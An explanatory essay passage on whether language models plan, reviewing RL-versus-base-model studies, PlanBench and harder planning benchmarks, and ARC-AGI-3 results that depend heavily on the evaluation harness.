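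The analogy fails because a bandit player has to get information from the machines, whereas a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it. When the model tries an approach and detects that it fails, that result already followed from the question, and the model gets no outside feedback during the attempt on whether it is right. Trying an approach is therefore more like the extra thinking steps in Sokoban than the first pull of a slot machine. The rules of arithmetic also stay the same across problems, whereas meta-RL usually varies the rewards or the effects of actions.

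The fit is better when the model can run code or play a game, because its actions then give it results it couldn't have worked out in advance.

### Did the training create the ability?

R1-Zero began with a model trained on human text, which may have already learned to plan from that text. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to plan, or may only have made it plan more often.

Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts.

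Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with a hundred attempts, the original model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still can't solve the second.

*ProRL* (2025), a paper by researchers at Nvidia, reports a different result after training a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it was given. So Yue and colleagues' finding may be less true of reinforcement learning in general than of the training runs they examined.

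In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues came closer to finding out what models learn from text. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The Qwen model improved far more. Before this training, it already did some checking and backtracking, while the Llama model did much less. When they gave the Llama model examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it caught up, and examples that reached wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. The model apparently needed to have seen the habits before it could learn through reinforcement when they were useful.

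"Selecting" an ability can matter a great deal in planning, where one bad step can ruin the whole plan. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step plan less than once in a thousand tries. At 98% per step, it succeeds two times in three.

### Blocks, trucks and meaningless names

The standard planning test for language models has been PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A "mystery" version keeps the same logic but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and very few of the mystery ones. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8%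 of the mystery ones.

Some models now solve nearly all of these problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them disguised. It also tested a pipeline in which the language model writes a formal description of the problem and a conventional planning program solves it. The pipeline made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, but it raised GPT-5 mini from 76.6% to 91.6%. A whole system's score can therefore depend a good deal on hand-coded planning.

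PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are also small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps in the best plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 new and much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks, across eight domains. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In a second version of the problems, random strings replaced all the names.

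| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scores rise sharply with the models trained to reason, and Corrêa and colleagues think this training probably explains GPT-5's jump. The conventional planners had 30 minutes on a single processor and often finished in seconds, so the language models used much more computation to reach a similar score.

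Random names don't completely rule out memory, because Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone. In the remaining four domains, which it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with random names and 141 with the ordinary ones. Recognition therefore can't account for most of its success.

GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps in a domain about lifts. A plan that long requires very careful bookkeeping, but it may not require any search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, a recipe that works for any number of blocks. Sokoban has no such recipe, and a bad push can make a problem unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

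### Games without instructions

The problems above all come with the rules and the goal fully stated, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes with neither. The player has to experiment to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan. Later levels build on earlier ones, and the score depends on the levels completed and how few actions the player uses. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever it learns about a game has to stay in its context. Of the tests of language models described here, this one is closest to the original question about meta-learning.

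When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures. In July, its page on Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 30.16%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 99.9% for the same model in different software.

That software is called a harness. It shows the game to the model, passes the model's moves back to the game, and determines how much of the past the model can access. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

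| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness matters more than the reasoning setting. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra scores 34 points more in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrected its own comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of that gap comes from the harness, because the earlier model had used the Standard one.

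Other companies' models may benefit as well. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retained reasoning and compression on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the harness it makes. If this self-reported result is right, a model with an official score of 30.16% can already play nearly perfectly with different software.

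#### Memory or planner?

The adapter supplies memory. As ARC Prize describes it, it contains no simulator of the games and no search procedure, so it doesn't do the planning. An RL² agent would also do badly if someone cleared most of its hidden state between moves and left it a short note, but we wouldn't call its intact hidden state a hand-coded planner. The people in ARC Prize's baseline could also remember their earlier moves.

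ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to give every company's model the same conditions, and because it thinks a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes. This is a reasonable test, but it measures a model's ability to decide what to write down as well as its ability to learn and plan.

In its notes, Astra developed a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it intended to make. In one game it recorded a plan to extend one mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first. The notes therefore contain a written world model and a plan based on it. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it can't have been relying on blind trial and error. But ARC Prize hasn't reported altering the notes to see whether the moves change, and Astra also scored high with reasoning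 set to "none", so it's unclear how much of the planning takes place in writing.

In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another program to check its predictions against what happened. The system used an explicit search procedure and a simulator, but the model wrote them during the game. The distinction between a learned planner and a hand-coded one was fairly clear for MuZero, but it doesn't really cover this case.

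ARC Prize says it doesn't regard Astra as a general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals. The result also gives little evidence about which part of the training was responsible. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

### Are the models imitating human plans?

Many researchers have argued that language models don't plan and only reproduce plans like those in their training text. Their best evidence was the early failures on disguised problems, because renaming the actions shouldn't affect a system that understands the logic. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, whose group also produced PlanBench, added the theoretical argument that a model can't be doing principled reasoning when it picks a word, because it uses a fixed amount of computation per word however hard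 the problem is (discussed by Maar and colleagues).

The theoretical argument seems correct when a model is producing a single word, because no fixed amount of computation is enough for every planning problem. The model could still do short-range planning, such as choosing a rhyme, and the argument is weaker once the model can write before it answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on the problems with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

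The evidence from disguised problems has largely reversed, at least for the strongest models. Success in unfamiliar games is even harder to explain as copying, because a stored plan is useless until the player has worked out the rules. A sceptic can fairly reply that the games reuse familiar ideas such as keys, mazes and patrols, and that the route finder Astra wrote is a type of program found in many textbooks.

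However, that reply is about where the method came from. A copied way of planning can work on a new problem where a copied plan may fail. Someone who learned from a textbook to list the options, follow each one through and drop those that fail is still planning when they do this in an unfamiliar maze. Similarly, Laskin and colleagues' transformer copied an algorithm's way of improving, then got better at tasks the algorithm had never attempted.

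The imitation view is probably right that language models learned much of their planning ability from human plans in text, but wrong if it means that they only retrieve finished plans. To find out how much meta-learning contributed, researchers would need to train a language model on text with all human planning removed, which might leave too little text to train on.
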